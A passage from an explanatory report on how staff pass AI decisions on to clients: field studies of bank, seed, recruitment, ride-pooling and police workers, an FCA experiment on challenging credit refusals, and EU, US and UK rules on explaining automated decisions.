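Participants in the number game also did better when the chatbot gave examples that contradicted their guesses. They found the rule 14.1% of the time, compared with 5.9% for those with the ordinary chatbot. Random examples worked even better, perhaps because they let people discover how the rule differed from their guess. The officer could similarly ask to see a random selection of refused applicants, instead of examples of refusals for short job tenure.

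A model can also ask questions instead of giving reasons. Danry and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which an AI turned the relevant information into questions for the user. People were better at spotting logically flawed statements with these questions than with no help or with explanations from an AI that was always right. A chatbot at the bank might ask, "If someone has been in a job for seven months, does it follow that they will miss repayments?" The officer then has to supply the missing step herself, and may notice that she can't. Danry and colleagues warn that a badly chosen question could also mislead people, who may find this harder to detect because the conclusion feels like their own.

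## How staff pass AI decisions on to clients and managers

Whether the loan officer gets her reasons from a list or a chatbot, she has to explain the decision to the applicant. She may change the reasons because she wants to look competent, can't inspect the model to check a reason that seems odd, and is facing an applicant who wants an answer that makes sense.

Most experiments on AI explanations don't examine how staff pass decisions on, so the evidence comes from researchers who watched or interviewed staff at work. These studies can uncover behaviour that nobody had thought to test, but they provide weaker evidence of what caused it.

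### Three workplaces where staff explained decisions they could not change

Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, compared a German bank, a company that develops and sells seed, and the recruitment department of a consumer-goods firm. In all three, management had handed a decision to an AI tool that staff could not easily overrule. Staff still had to present the results to the people they served, whom the paper calls clients, although many were managers in the same firm.

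| | Bank | Seed company | Consumer-goods firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who explained | Loan consultants | Seed sorters | Recruiters |
| Their clients | Loan customers | Supply chain managers | Senior managers |
| What the AI decided | Whether to grant a loan | Which seeds to keep | Which candidates to interview |
| What the tool gave staff | A page of reasons for each refusal | Graphs of the most important features | Personality scores and a word cloud of traits |
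| Fieldwork | 2019–2025 | 2021–2023 | 2018–2022 |
| Days of observation | About 31 | About 170 | About 180 |

Each researcher had been studying one of these workplaces separately, and they noticed the common problem only when they compared notes. They identified four ways in which staff explained the AI's decisions:

- Masking: hiding the AI's output and explaining the decision from one's own expertise.
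- Showcasing: presenting the AI's output as objective and keeping one's own judgement out of it.
- Enhancing: adding newly learned expertise to the AI's output.
- Calibrating: reworking the output itself to suit the audience.

### The bank: reasons the model had not used

Until 2017 the bank's loan consultants had much discretion. They could approve a borderline customer at a higher interest rate, for example, and they could explain a refusal because they had made it. Then management told them to enter each customer's details into the AI tool and click "make a decision". For each refusal, the tool produced a page of bullet points that approximated the reasons.

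These reasons often puzzled the consultants. One complained that the tool could refuse someone with an above-average income and no debts and give "unstable financial situation" as the reason.

The consultants responded by masking, which meant keeping the screen turned away from the customer and explaining the decision in their own terms. If they didn't believe the listed reason, they replaced it with one that had been common in the past, such as a bad credit history or a new income threshold. One consultant found it convenient to blame the threshold on inflation or the currency market, and asked, "How should the customer know?"

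The consultants were afraid for their jobs, because a customer who saw how little the consultant now decided might as well apply online. One consultant spoke of "rationalizing myself out of the equation".

The consultants may have been right to doubt the reason listed on the page, but they knew nothing else about the model that would have supported a different one. A consultant with such doubts could tell the customer that the reason is unclear.

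An invented reason can harm clients. Suppose the officer in the loan example finds "short job tenure" unconvincing and instead tells the applicant that the bank has raised its income threshold. The applicant might spend a year trying to earn more, although her income was already counting slightly in her favour. She wouldn't hear that she would have got the loan if she had had lower card balances and asked for £6,000.

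Customers at the German bank sometimes noticed that something was wrong. In one meeting, a consultant blamed a customer's credit history. The customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted there must be an entry the customer didn't know about. The customer answered, "Mhm, okay, weird." Other customers said the consultant presumably knew best, or that they might try another bank.

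The consultants therefore heard little criticism, and most customers applied for a loan only once in several years. The consultants may have read too much into a customer's silence. Suppose 90% of customers accept a good explanation without protest and 70% accept a bad one. If a consultant is initially 50% sure that her explanation was good, the customer's silence should raise that to only 56%.

Masking was still the usual practice in 2025. Mayer and colleagues suggest that it may have backfired, and quote a bank manager who feared that customers would see no value in branches because they would feel the technology did everything. But that is a problem with automation itself, so consultants who had shown customers the tool's page might have had the same problem.

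### The seed company: learning what the images meant

Seed sorters used to judge seeds by eye and by hand, and supply chain managers relied on their advice when deciding which buyer should get which batch. The AI tool replaced the sorters' judgement with analysis of X-ray, chlorophyll and light-based images. The machines sorted the seeds as soon as they had analysed them, so nobody could reverse a decision.

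At first, the sorters hid the AI's role, as the loan consultants did. When the machine graded a batch as poor, they looked for a visible defect and gave that as the reason. One sorter said you mention the colour or the size, "even if that was not the reason from the model".

Unlike the bank's customers, the managers followed up. One called to ask why the machine had rejected so many seeds. The sorter hesitated, glanced at the graph and said it was probably discoloration. Later that week, the manager complained in a team meeting that "color" was not enough information to plan where to send the seed.

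The sorters worked with the machines every day and had begun to notice recurring features in the images. They wondered whether these features meant slow or uneven growth, and ran small research projects that compared them with results in the field. They also started meeting the managers every week to go through the images and ask where each batch was going. The managers came to rely more on the sorters' explanations.

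The sorters had learned something useful, but mainly about seeds rather than the model's decisions. Uneven chlorophyll might predict uneven growth even if the model hadn't used it. The research projects could test whether a feature predicted growth, but the paper describes no test of whether the model had used it. A manager choosing where to send a batch probably doesn't need the second test, but a refused borrower who wants to dispute the decision does, so the sorters' solution might not work as well in a bank.

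Managers also used the sorters' explanations to answer complaints from buyers. In some cases they refused a refund, arguing that the buyer had looked after the seed badly. The paper doesn't report whether those complaints were justified.

### The recruiters: scores without a scale

The recruiters had less of a reputation to protect. Senior managers had long questioned the recruiters' choices, believing that their own business experience made them better judges of candidates. These doubts mattered to the recruiters because their appraisals depended on how many of their candidates passed the interview.

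When an AI tool took over the screening in 2018, the recruiters saw a chance to win these arguments. They put its scores and word clouds on their slides and left out their own opinions, although one admitted to having "no clue why these traits were chosen". Showcasing the tool's output worked at first, consistent with people's deference to machine scores.

In 2019 the managers began to ask what the numbers meant. One asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiter said it was low, and the manager asked why.

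The recruiters began calibrating at the end of that year, when they started a four-month project with the tool's developers to design a new automatic report. The report described each score in words, plotted the candidate's traits against those of high- and low-performing employees, and suggested interview questions about the weaker traits. The recruiters wrote the descriptions and chose the comparison groups, but they presented the report as the tool's work.

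A recruiter can make the same score look weak or strong by choosing the comparison group. A hypothetical candidate who scores 60 for assertiveness looks weak if the report compares her with successful salespeople, who average 70, and the manager will question her about it. She looks strong if the report uses successful accountants, who average 50. The manager sees a chart from an AI tool and has little reason to suspect that a recruiter chose the group.

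Managers readily used the new report. One manager doubted a candidate's motivation but argued for hiring her, partly because she had the highest AI score. The study doesn't report whether high scorers did better in the job. Mayer and colleagues expect that recruiters who hide their own contribution will eventually look dispensable, but the fieldwork ended too early to show whether this happens.

### Reputation and repeated contact

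The paper explains these differences with two conditions. The first is whether clients value the staff's knowledge as something they lack. If they do, staff see the AI as a threat and mask it, but staff whose knowledge is doubted can gain by showcasing the AI. The second is whether staff see the same clients often enough to learn what is wrong with their own explanations.

| | Staff see the same clients repeatedly | Staff see most clients once |
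|---|---|---|
| Clients value the staff's knowledge | Seed sorters: masking, then enhancing | Loan consultants: masking throughout |
| Clients doubt the staff's knowledge | Recruiters: showcasing, then calibrating | No case |

The model fits all three cases, but Mayer and colleagues built it from those cases, so the fit doesn't test it. The evidence on repeated contact comes mainly from comparing the seed company with the bank, but the two also differed in other ways. The bank's customers were outsiders who could go elsewhere, while the supply chain managers were colleagues who could complain at a meeting. The seed sorters could also check their theories by seeing whether the seeds grew, whereas a loan consultant never finds out whether a refused customer would have repaid.

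The researchers also spent far fewer days observing the bank than the other two workplaces, so they had less chance to notice consultants who behaved differently. Interviews with 55 consultants and 15 customers partly make up for this.

A study of call centres could fill the empty cell and test the model better, because agents there often deal with customers who doubt their expertise and will never speak to them again. If the model is right, agents who pass on AI decisions will point to the system's output from the start and keep doing so, even when this leaves callers confused.

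A more serious problem is that the paper counts an explanation as successful if clients understand and accept the decision, which strengthens the expert's authority. By that standard, the seed sorters and recruiters did well and the loan consultants did badly. But a false reason does more harm to a customer who believes it than to one who leaves unconvinced and tries another bank.

For the same reason, more contact with clients would not necessarily have made the consultants more truthful. Clients can say which explanations they find vague or unhelpful, but they usually can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model, so consultants who saw the same clients every week might have learned to invent more convincing reasons.

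### Answering for someone else's decision

Loan staff in the United States described a similar position. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who used AI at work, including five bankers and loan officers who passed on the decisions of automated underwriting systems, which approve or refuse loans. One banker said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Lee, Lee and Mutlu call a worker who has to answer to customers for an institution's AI decision an explainer-of-record.

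Staff often had little to tell clients. A loan officer said the system just returned "no" or "refer with caution". He recalled two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and all he could do was apologise. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought such cases deserved different treatment, but the system gave them few ways to record the circumstances.

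Lee and colleagues call this mismatch accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers remain accountable for decisions they no longer control. The asymmetry affects what kind of explanation workers need. The doctors in the study still made the final decision, so they wanted help checking the AI, such as a warning that a scan was poor quality. The loan staff wanted to know what a customer could change to get a different answer. In a design exercise during the same sessions, finance workers produced counterfactual explanations addressed to customers.

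None of the loan staff quoted in the paper admitted to inventing reasons. They may have been more honest with customers than the German consultants were, or less open with the interviewer. The researchers did not interview customers, who could have given another account of these conversations. Nearly all the evidence on each way of using AI also came from a single sector, so it is unclear how much the loan staff's needs came from their lack of authority and how much from the nature of lending.

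Drivers have to answer even faster. For *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers at Shucle, a South Korean service that carries several passengers at once. An automated system matches the passengers, chooses the route and sets the order of stops. A route that saves time overall can be a detour for one passenger, who then asks the driver why they are going the wrong way.

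The drivers had little training in how the system made its decisions, but they still gave passengers explanations, because passengers might distrust a driver who had none. One driver would say that another passenger had joined, a second that the service adjusts routes because it pools riders, and a third that this was the most efficient route overall.

These answers differ in how informative they are. The passenger can check the first by seeing whether somebody else gets in. The second is true of the service in general, so it comes close to a placebic explanation. The third is a claim about the system's calculations that the driver can't verify, although the system does aim for efficiency.

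Passengers also rate their rides, and the ratings count towards the driver's evaluation. The passengers who hear a driver's explanation therefore help to grade the driver, and they can judge more easily whether the explanation is satisfying than whether it is true. Under this pressure, one driver apologised for delays as if he or she had caused them, and another admitted to speeding to make up lost time.

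Sohn and colleagues warn that drivers' explanations may differ from the system's actual logic, but they did not compare the two, so the study can't show how often the drivers were wrong. It does show that drivers improvise explanations even when the system is working properly.

### From passing on predictions to replacing them

Police intelligence officers in another study went further and eventually stopped passing on the AI's output. For *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022) followed the Dutch police for 31 months as they used a model to predict where and when burglaries and other common crimes would happen. The managers who assigned patrols didn't use the model themselves but relied on the intelligence officers to turn its coloured maps into advice. These officers were back-office staff who had previously spent most of their time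 searching databases.

The intelligence officers began as messengers, copying every prediction into a long document. Managers ignored it because it had no clear focus and gave no causes.

The officers then began interpreting the model's predictions. They asked its developers which factors lay behind each prediction, and one officer said even the top three would help. The developers gave them the full list of variables but said the model's reasoning was too complex to display. So the officers searched police records for plausible causes and added details such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts. They also cut the average of 28 time slots and 56 locations to five time slots and two locations.

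One officer explained that the right response depended on why the model had predicted burglaries. The police could send a patrol if the prediction was based on past burglaries in the area, but should warn residents to improve their locks if it was based on the area's wealth. An officer who guessed the wrong reason could therefore recommend the wrong response.

The officers also deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as burglaries in places with none the week before. Some of these predictions were probably wrong, but the police learn little from a forecast of more burglaries in a street that has just had several. Deleting the surprising predictions made the model look more sensible but may have made it less useful.

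The developers had kept data about individuals out of the model to prevent profiling. But managers said the predictions would mean more to them with suspects attached, so the officers also began to include people who had been criminally active in the area. Managers could then take the model's forecast for an area as suggesting who might commit a crime there, which the model had no data to support.

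In the end the officers became what Waardenburg and colleagues call curators. They built a spreadsheet tool from past crime reports, made their own recommendations and used the model only as a check, if at all. Managers received one slide of advice without a source and usually followed it, unaware that it now came from the officers rather than the model. The head of the intelligence department wanted to keep "these choices away from police management".

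The officers' advice may have been better than the model's, since they knew things it didn't. But when they once reported that it was predicting car break-ins where cars were not allowed, a developer replied that the place was a parking area. While the officers were still interpreting the model's predictions, burglaries in their station's area fell by 47% in a year. Managers gave the model much of the credit, although the officers had edited its predictions and burglaries could have fallen for other reasons. Once the officers had hidden their switch from the model's predictions to their own advice, managers could no longer compare the two records.

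The study attributes the officers' difficulties largely to the opacity of machine learning, but its description of the model suggests a simpler problem. The model was a logistic regression with 47 predictive variables, which combines them in a weighted sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Here p is the probability of a crime, each x is the value of a variable, and each b is its weight. The developers could have produced a feature attribution by multiplying each weight by the difference between the location's value and the average. Suppose recent burglaries have a weight of 0.4 and the location has had three more than average. The three extra burglaries add 1.2 to the sum, which multiplies the odds of another burglary by about 3.3. Sorting these contributions would have given the officers the three variables that contributed most.

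Such a list would have been faithful to the model, though it would not have established what causes burglary. The officers didn't have one because the developers worked in a different building, met them about twice a year and didn't think they needed technical details. A bank with a more complex credit model would have a harder problem, because its explanation tool can often only approximate the model.

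### When nobody mentions the AI

Staff can also keep using an AI's output but stop mentioning where it came from. Kwak (2026), in *When AI Becomes Routine*, analysed about 1,900 hours of Korean commentary on the board game Go from 2016 to 2025. Go programs now play far better than people, and commentators use them to judge who is winning. In a sample of professional broadcasts from 2021 onwards, a graph of the AI's estimate was on screen about 98% of the time, yet only 2.63% of the commentators' sentences clearly referred to the AI, by name or through its figures. Commentators still talked about win rates and point leads, but increasingly left out the word "AI".

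Kwak argues that naming the source lets an audience question it. A viewer who hears "the AI gives White an 80% chance" can ask which AI it was and how reliable it is in such positions, whereas "White is at 80%" sounds like a fact about the game. The commentators may have left out the source because viewers could already see the graph, not because they wanted to hide anything. The omission also does little harm in Go, where the AI is almost always a better judge than the commentator.

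A loan applicant has no graph to look at, and the bank's model is much less reliable than a Go program. If the loan officer says "you're a high risk for us", she takes this as the bank's opinion of her. Unless someone tells her that a model produced the rating, she has no reason to ask how often the model is wrong about people who have been in their jobs for seven months.

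## What recipients understand and what the law requires

The loan applicant receives the explanation last and has the most at stake. She can't see the model, and what she does next depends on what the bank tells her. If the explanation feels like a proper answer, she may be satisfied. She understands it if she can correctly say what counted against her. She may also spot an error, such as a credit card in her file that she closed two years ago. And she may be able to have the file corrected, dispute the refusal or apply again with a better chance.

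An explanation can achieve one of these outcomes without the others. The German loan consultants who invented reasons could leave their customers satisfied but misinformed. The applicant could spot the closed card without knowing anything about the model, or fully understand the refusal but have nobody to appeal to.

Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, call an explanation actionable if it helps someone do something about a decision, and contestable if it helps them challenge it. They argue that companies have good commercial reasons to provide such explanations to the professionals who use their systems, but little reason to provide them to the people affected by the decisions. A bank, for example, gains little by showing a customer it has turned down how to prove it wrong. This is a position paper without new data, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

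### The FCA's experiment on credit decisions

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, has published an experiment on whether explanations help people spot errors. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for a credit card. Each person saw five applications, with the applicant's details, the lender's decision and an explanation of how an algorithm had contributed to it. The researchers warned everyone that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for each decision they correctly accepted or challenged.

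Two of the decisions were right, one an acceptance and one a refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals:

1. The algorithm had used a wrong record, a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's details.
2. The algorithm had looked only at debt collection accounts, ignoring an income of £180,000 and low use of credit.
3. The algorithm had ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

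Participants could check only the first error directly. For the other two, they had to judge whether the refusal made sense.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four types of explanation:

- A data list showed everything the algorithm could have used, with its source and the average for past applicants. It did not show which items had mattered.
- A factor list showed only the items the algorithm had used, how important each was and whether it had helped or hurt the application.
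- A combined list showed the same factors as the factor list and added their sources and averages.
- The fourth type added the algorithm's rule to the combined list. One such rule was to reject anyone with a debt collection account in the past 24 months.

| | Data list | Factor list | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the refusal based on a wrong record | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
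| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored a high income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Correctly named the most important factor | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Thought the information was sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

People with the data list were the least satisfied with the amount of information and the least confident, but they judged the most decisions correctly, 82% across all five. Those who also saw the rule judged 75% correctly. The other three types of explanation stated which factor mattered most and, as expected, people learned it. These explanations also contained a clue to the third error, since income was missing from the list of factors the algorithm had used. Yet people who had that clue challenged the refusal less often.

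Belton and colleagues suggest that people who can see an algorithm's logic check whether it was followed, not whether it is any good. The best evidence comes from the two groups shown the combined list, which saw the same information except that one also saw the rule. Adding the rule reduced challenges to the one-factor refusal by 12 percentage points and to the refusal that ignored income by 5 points.

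The data list may have had an advantage over the other types because it drew attention to a fact in the applicant's favour, rather than because it kept the algorithm's logic out of sight. It showed the applicant's income of £280,000 next to the average for past applicants, which was about £43,000, so the income would have stood out. The other groups could find the income in the applicant's details, but their explanations did not include this comparison because the algorithm hadn't used income.

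Also, not everyone who accepted the second and third refusals was necessarily mistaken. The researchers called a refusal wrong if it didn't match their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. As they acknowledge, lenders set their own criteria, and the risk of missed payments may be only one of them. Someone who reads that a lender turns down everyone with a recent debt collection account might reasonably conclude that the lender had applied its policy, even if they thought the policy foolish.

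The experiment could not fully test whether the data list made people too ready to challenge decisions. In the one correct refusal, 94% of the data-list group accepted the decision, about the same as in the other groups. But the applicant had four recent debt collection accounts, a below-average income and had used 96% of her credit limit, so almost anyone would have turned her down. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it could not test whether any of the four types was better than none.

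Showing the rule seems to have confused people about who made the decision. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) includes the lender's messages, which stated that the algorithm helped staff find riskier applications and did not decide alone. Later, 46% of people shown the data list chose the correct description of the algorithm's role, compared with 34% of those shown the rule. A rule ending "then Reject the application" could easily make readers think that no person was involved.

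The messages also told applicants that they could challenge the decision, but the lender would reconsider only if they gave "a valid, appropriate reason". Participants only had to click and pick a reason from a list, whereas a real applicant would have to explain the reason in her own words, perhaps gather documents, and wait. The experiment therefore measured whether people spotted errors, which is only the first step towards getting them corrected.

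### What people prefer to receive

If people can't tell how useful an explanation is to them, asking which kind they prefer won't identify the most useful one. Preferences still matter, because people may ignore an explanation they dislike.

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, measured preferences with a method from market research. They showed people in the United States pairs of explanations that differed in several ways at once, asked which they would prefer in a given person's place, and worked out from many such choices how much each feature mattered. The explanations differed in three respects:

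- Format: a counterfactual, a ranking of the factors that had contributed to the decision, or a ranking that also included factors that had counted the other way.
- Complexity: three factors or six.
- Specificity: concrete items, such as a visit to basketballnews.com, or general ones, such as an interest in sports websites.

In the first study, 216 people considered online advertisements and loan refusals. The results give each feature of an explanation a score. If two explanations differ in only one feature, and their scores for it differ by d, someone with average preferences picks the higher-scoring one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). For advertisements, the ranking of contributing factors scored 0.77 and the counterfactual −0.44, a difference of about 1.2, so the probability of picking the ranking is 77%. The table applies the same calculation to the other choices.

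| Probability of preferring | Advertisement | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking of contributing factors to a counterfactual | 77% | 46% |
| Six factors to three | 66% | 72% |
| Specific factors to general ones | 41% | 66% |

Counterfactuals were clearly unpopular for advertisements, but for refused loans the 46% is too close to an even split to show a reliable preference between the formats.

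A second study with 960 people compared approved and refused loans, for sums ranging from the price of a laptop to a mortgage. Counterfactuals were unpopular for approved loans, but participants again had no clear favourite format for refused ones. Ramon and colleagues had predicted this, arguing that people find it more natural to think about why something happened than why it might not have happened, and that after a refusal the counterfactual describes the outcome the applicant wanted. A simpler reason may be that applicants who got their loan don't need to know what would have led to a refusal.

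These respondents' preference for six factors over three doesn't contradict Lombrozo's results, because they were choosing how much to hear about one decision rather than choosing between rival explanations. Six factors is also a short list, and the studies did not test longer ones.

Ramon and colleagues measured only people's preferences. They did not test whether people understood the explanations they chose or could act on them. Respondents were also choosing on behalf of an imaginary consumer, so no real loan was at stake.

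The most useful format depends on what the applicant needs to do. If the bank's file wrongly records a missed payment, a six-item ranking that includes "missed payment" lets her spot the mistake. A counterfactual about her card balances would not, even if it were true. But if the file is correct and she wants to borrow next month, the counterfactual is more useful. Asking her which format she prefers won't show which is more useful, because she doesn't yet know whether the file is correct.

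### Patients and their doctors

A patient usually hears about an AI's output from a doctor and may judge the doctor by it. Ramon and colleagues cite experiments in which people resisted medical AI when they thought it would overlook what was unique about them. *AI aversion or appreciation?* similarly finds that people prefer humans when they want personal treatment. A doctor who says only "the system flagged your scan" might therefore seem less attentive than one who describes how the result fits the patient's history.

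That is an inference, because resistance to medical AI is not the same as a low opinion of doctors who use it. A patient could refuse a diagnosis from software alone and still be glad that the doctor had consulted it. The more personal account could also mislead the patient. If the model received only the scan, the doctor needs to make clear that she, not the model, considered the patient's history.

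Patients sometimes accept AI decisions too readily rather than resisting them. Mansi and colleagues cite research in which distrust of human institutions, fear or a sense of obligation could lead people to accept decisions they should have questioned. For example, someone who expects a human official to treat her unfairly may welcome a machine without asking how it works.

Doctors also have their own interests. Mansi and colleagues describe how fear of malpractice claims leads doctors to order more tests and spend longer explaining risks, so a doctor may explain an AI result partly with a future lawsuit in mind. But doctors can also be a patient's best ally when an insurer uses an opaque algorithm to refuse treatment, because they have the medical knowledge to dispute the refusal if the insurer gives a specific enough reason. Without such a reason, some patients have had to sue for coverage.

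### What the law requires

Legal rules set a minimum for some of these explanations. They differ in who has to explain and what the explanation must cover.

| Rule | Who must act | For whom | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation responsible for the automated processing | The person the data describe, on request | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
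| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a high-risk system | The person affected by the decision | The role of the AI and the main elements of the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly the system's provider | Staff who oversee the system | A design that people can oversee effectively |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The refused applicant | Specific reasons for the refusal |

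### A refused phone contract in Austria

The leading European ruling arose after a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score, which suggested that her credit standing was very good. It argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more.

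In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation or close to one. Mansi and colleagues cite research in which judges found counterfactual explanations unintuitive, so a legally adequate format can itself need explaining.

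The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible reason that does not reflect how the decision was made. The agency could not satisfy the law by explaining a favourable score if it had used an unfavourable one to assess her. Invented reasons like those of the German loan consultants would also fail if their bank gave them in answer to a formal request.

Enforcing this standard is harder, because someone first has to suspect that the stated reason is false. CK could see that her good score contradicted the refusal. An applicant who is told "short job tenure" when the model really relied on her postcode has no such clue.

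The Vienna court handling CK's case had warned that a company could give incorrect information if nobody could verify it. A court-appointed expert wanted the agency to disclose its formula and a list of scores produced by the same method over a year, so that CK could check her own score. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require that. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An independent body can then compare the explanation with the model's workings, but only after a dispute has begun.

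The ruling also sets no standard for how closely an approximation must match the model. A bank that passes on a SHAP or LIME explanation in good faith may not know whether the explanation describes the principles actually applied. A counterfactual can also be true but useless to the applicant, like the one about three years in her job.

Article 15 also gives people access to their personal data, so they can check whether the data are correct. An applicant who asks for both her data and the logic behind the decision can look for mistakes in her file as well as ways to change the result.

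The right to an explanation in CK's case applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. These rights should apply if the loan officer merely reads out the model's refusal, but may not if she seriously reconsiders each case.

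CK's case also shows that recognising a failure to explain a decision may not lead to prompt action. In October 2019, an Austrian court found in a final decision that the agency had not given her enough information, but the authority responsible for enforcing the decision concluded that the agency had already done enough. More than five years after that ruling, the Court of Justice was still settling what the agency had to tell her in a dispute over a €10 contract.

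### The EU AI Act and its delayed start

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions made by people. The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets someone ask for an explanation if an organisation used a listed high-risk system to reach a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The person must believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the National Law Review, the list includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment.

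Article 86 entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. An officer who says "you're a high risk for us" without mentioning the model would not meet this requirement. An explanation that cites an invented income threshold shouldn't meet it either, because no such threshold was part of the decision. The case is harder when the officer passes on an unfaithful reason in good faith. The bank could correctly explain that the model estimated a 14% risk and that the bank refuses anyone above 10%, yet be wrong about why the estimate was so high. It is unclear from the article's wording whether that would be enough.

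Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before then.

Another provision of the amending law suggests that, for now, few people can claim an explanation under Article 86. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules take effect, the Act generally covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. On its face, this would let a private bank keep an old credit model outside Article 86 as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Much may then depend on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

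Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them, such as the loan officer, can do so effectively. It names automation bias as a tendency those people should be able to remain aware of, and says they should also be able to interpret the output correctly and overrule it. An explanation that misrepresented the model would make this harder, however convincing it was. For credit systems, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027.

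Awareness alone may not change much. Everyone in the FCA experiment had read that the algorithm could make errors, yet 69% of those who saw its rule accepted the refusal that ignored a £280,000 income. Every group got the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped, but it clearly wasn't enough. Article 14 also names only automation bias, which doesn't cover an officer who trusts the model because its decisions match her view of job-changers, or who avoids opening its explanations.

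The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the amended Act no longer requires organisations to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must take measures to support its development, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. A bank could therefore comply even if some of its officers still didn't understand the explanations they passed on.

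### Refused credit in the United States and Britain

American law is narrower but more direct about accuracy. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons. PYMNTS reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, under its then director Rohit Chopra, read this to require accurate, specific reasons however complex the lender's model is. Chopra said using an algorithm the company "doesn't understand" was no excuse.

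On that interpretation, a lender cannot give a plausible but unfaithful reason, because it would be inaccurate, and presumably cannot say only "did not meet our lending criteria", because that is not specific. The bureau also said that lenders must disclose reasons even when they may surprise or upset applicants because the data have no obvious connection with their finances. If the hour at which an applicant submitted a form had counted against her, the lender would have to say so, even though "short job tenure" would sound more sensible. A later director could withdraw the bureau's guidance, but the Act's requirement to give reasons would remain.

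An American applicant therefore has a strong claim to the true reasons for a decision, but those reasons need not include what would have changed it. For example, "high card balances" can be an accurate and specific reason even if the lender doesn't say how far she would have to reduce them.

Belton and colleagues note that the rules of Britain's FCA don't deal directly with explaining AI. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which governs how firms treat retail customers, requires firms to give people the information they need to make informed decisions and, where appropriate, to test whether their communications lead to good outcomes. Data protection law applies separately. A lender that tested its explanations only by asking customers whether they had enough information would probably choose the version with the rule, which 78% of participants in the FCA experiment thought sufficient. Those participants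 were the least likely to challenge the two refusals that rested on poor reasoning.

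## Designing an explanation workflow that allows for these biases

Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 loans, and its tool's explanations are faithful to the model in 90% of cases. The loan officers understand 80% of the faithful explanations and pass on 70% of those unchanged. None of these invented rates looks alarming on its own, but together they mean that only 504 of the 1,000 applicants hear the model's reason intact.

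The average also doesn't show which reasons are left out. German loan consultants replaced the reasons they found hard to believe, so suppose the officers find 300 of the 900 faithful explanations odd.

| | Ordinary reasons | Odd reasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanations | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| Officer understands them | 510 | 210 | 720 |
| Officer passes them on unchanged | 420 | 84 | 504 |

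On these figures, 70% of the ordinary reasons reach the applicant but only 28% of the odd ones do, even though an odd reason is often the best clue that something has gone wrong.

### Nine steps for one refused loan

An explanation workflow is the steps, people and records an organisation uses to produce, check, pass on and follow up an AI explanation. The table shows one for the refused £10,000 loan, assuming the officer can send a refusal to a second reviewer.

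| Step | Bias or problem it addresses | Main cost | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the explanation against the model | Accepting a reason because it is plausible | Someone must deal with the failures | Technical tests exist, but they can disagree |
| 2. Record the officer's own view | Automation bias | Time, and attachment to a first view | Several trials, mixed results |
| 3. Show the AI's output and explanation | Guessing at the model's reasons | Reading time | Many trials, small gains |
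| 4. Ask for evidence for and against | Confirmation bias | Effort, and more rejection of good advice | A few trials, mixed results |
| 5. Reveal colleagues' views | Social proof | Local knowledge arrives late | No known trial with AI explanations |
| 6. Write the reason for the applicant | Liking for simple or empty reasons | Drafting time | Field studies of the problem only |
| 7. Compare it with the model's recorded reason | Swapping an odd reason for a familiar one | Staff may feel watched | No known trial |
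| 8. Ask the applicant to say it back | Illusion of understanding | A longer, more awkward meeting | Hardly tested for AI decisions |
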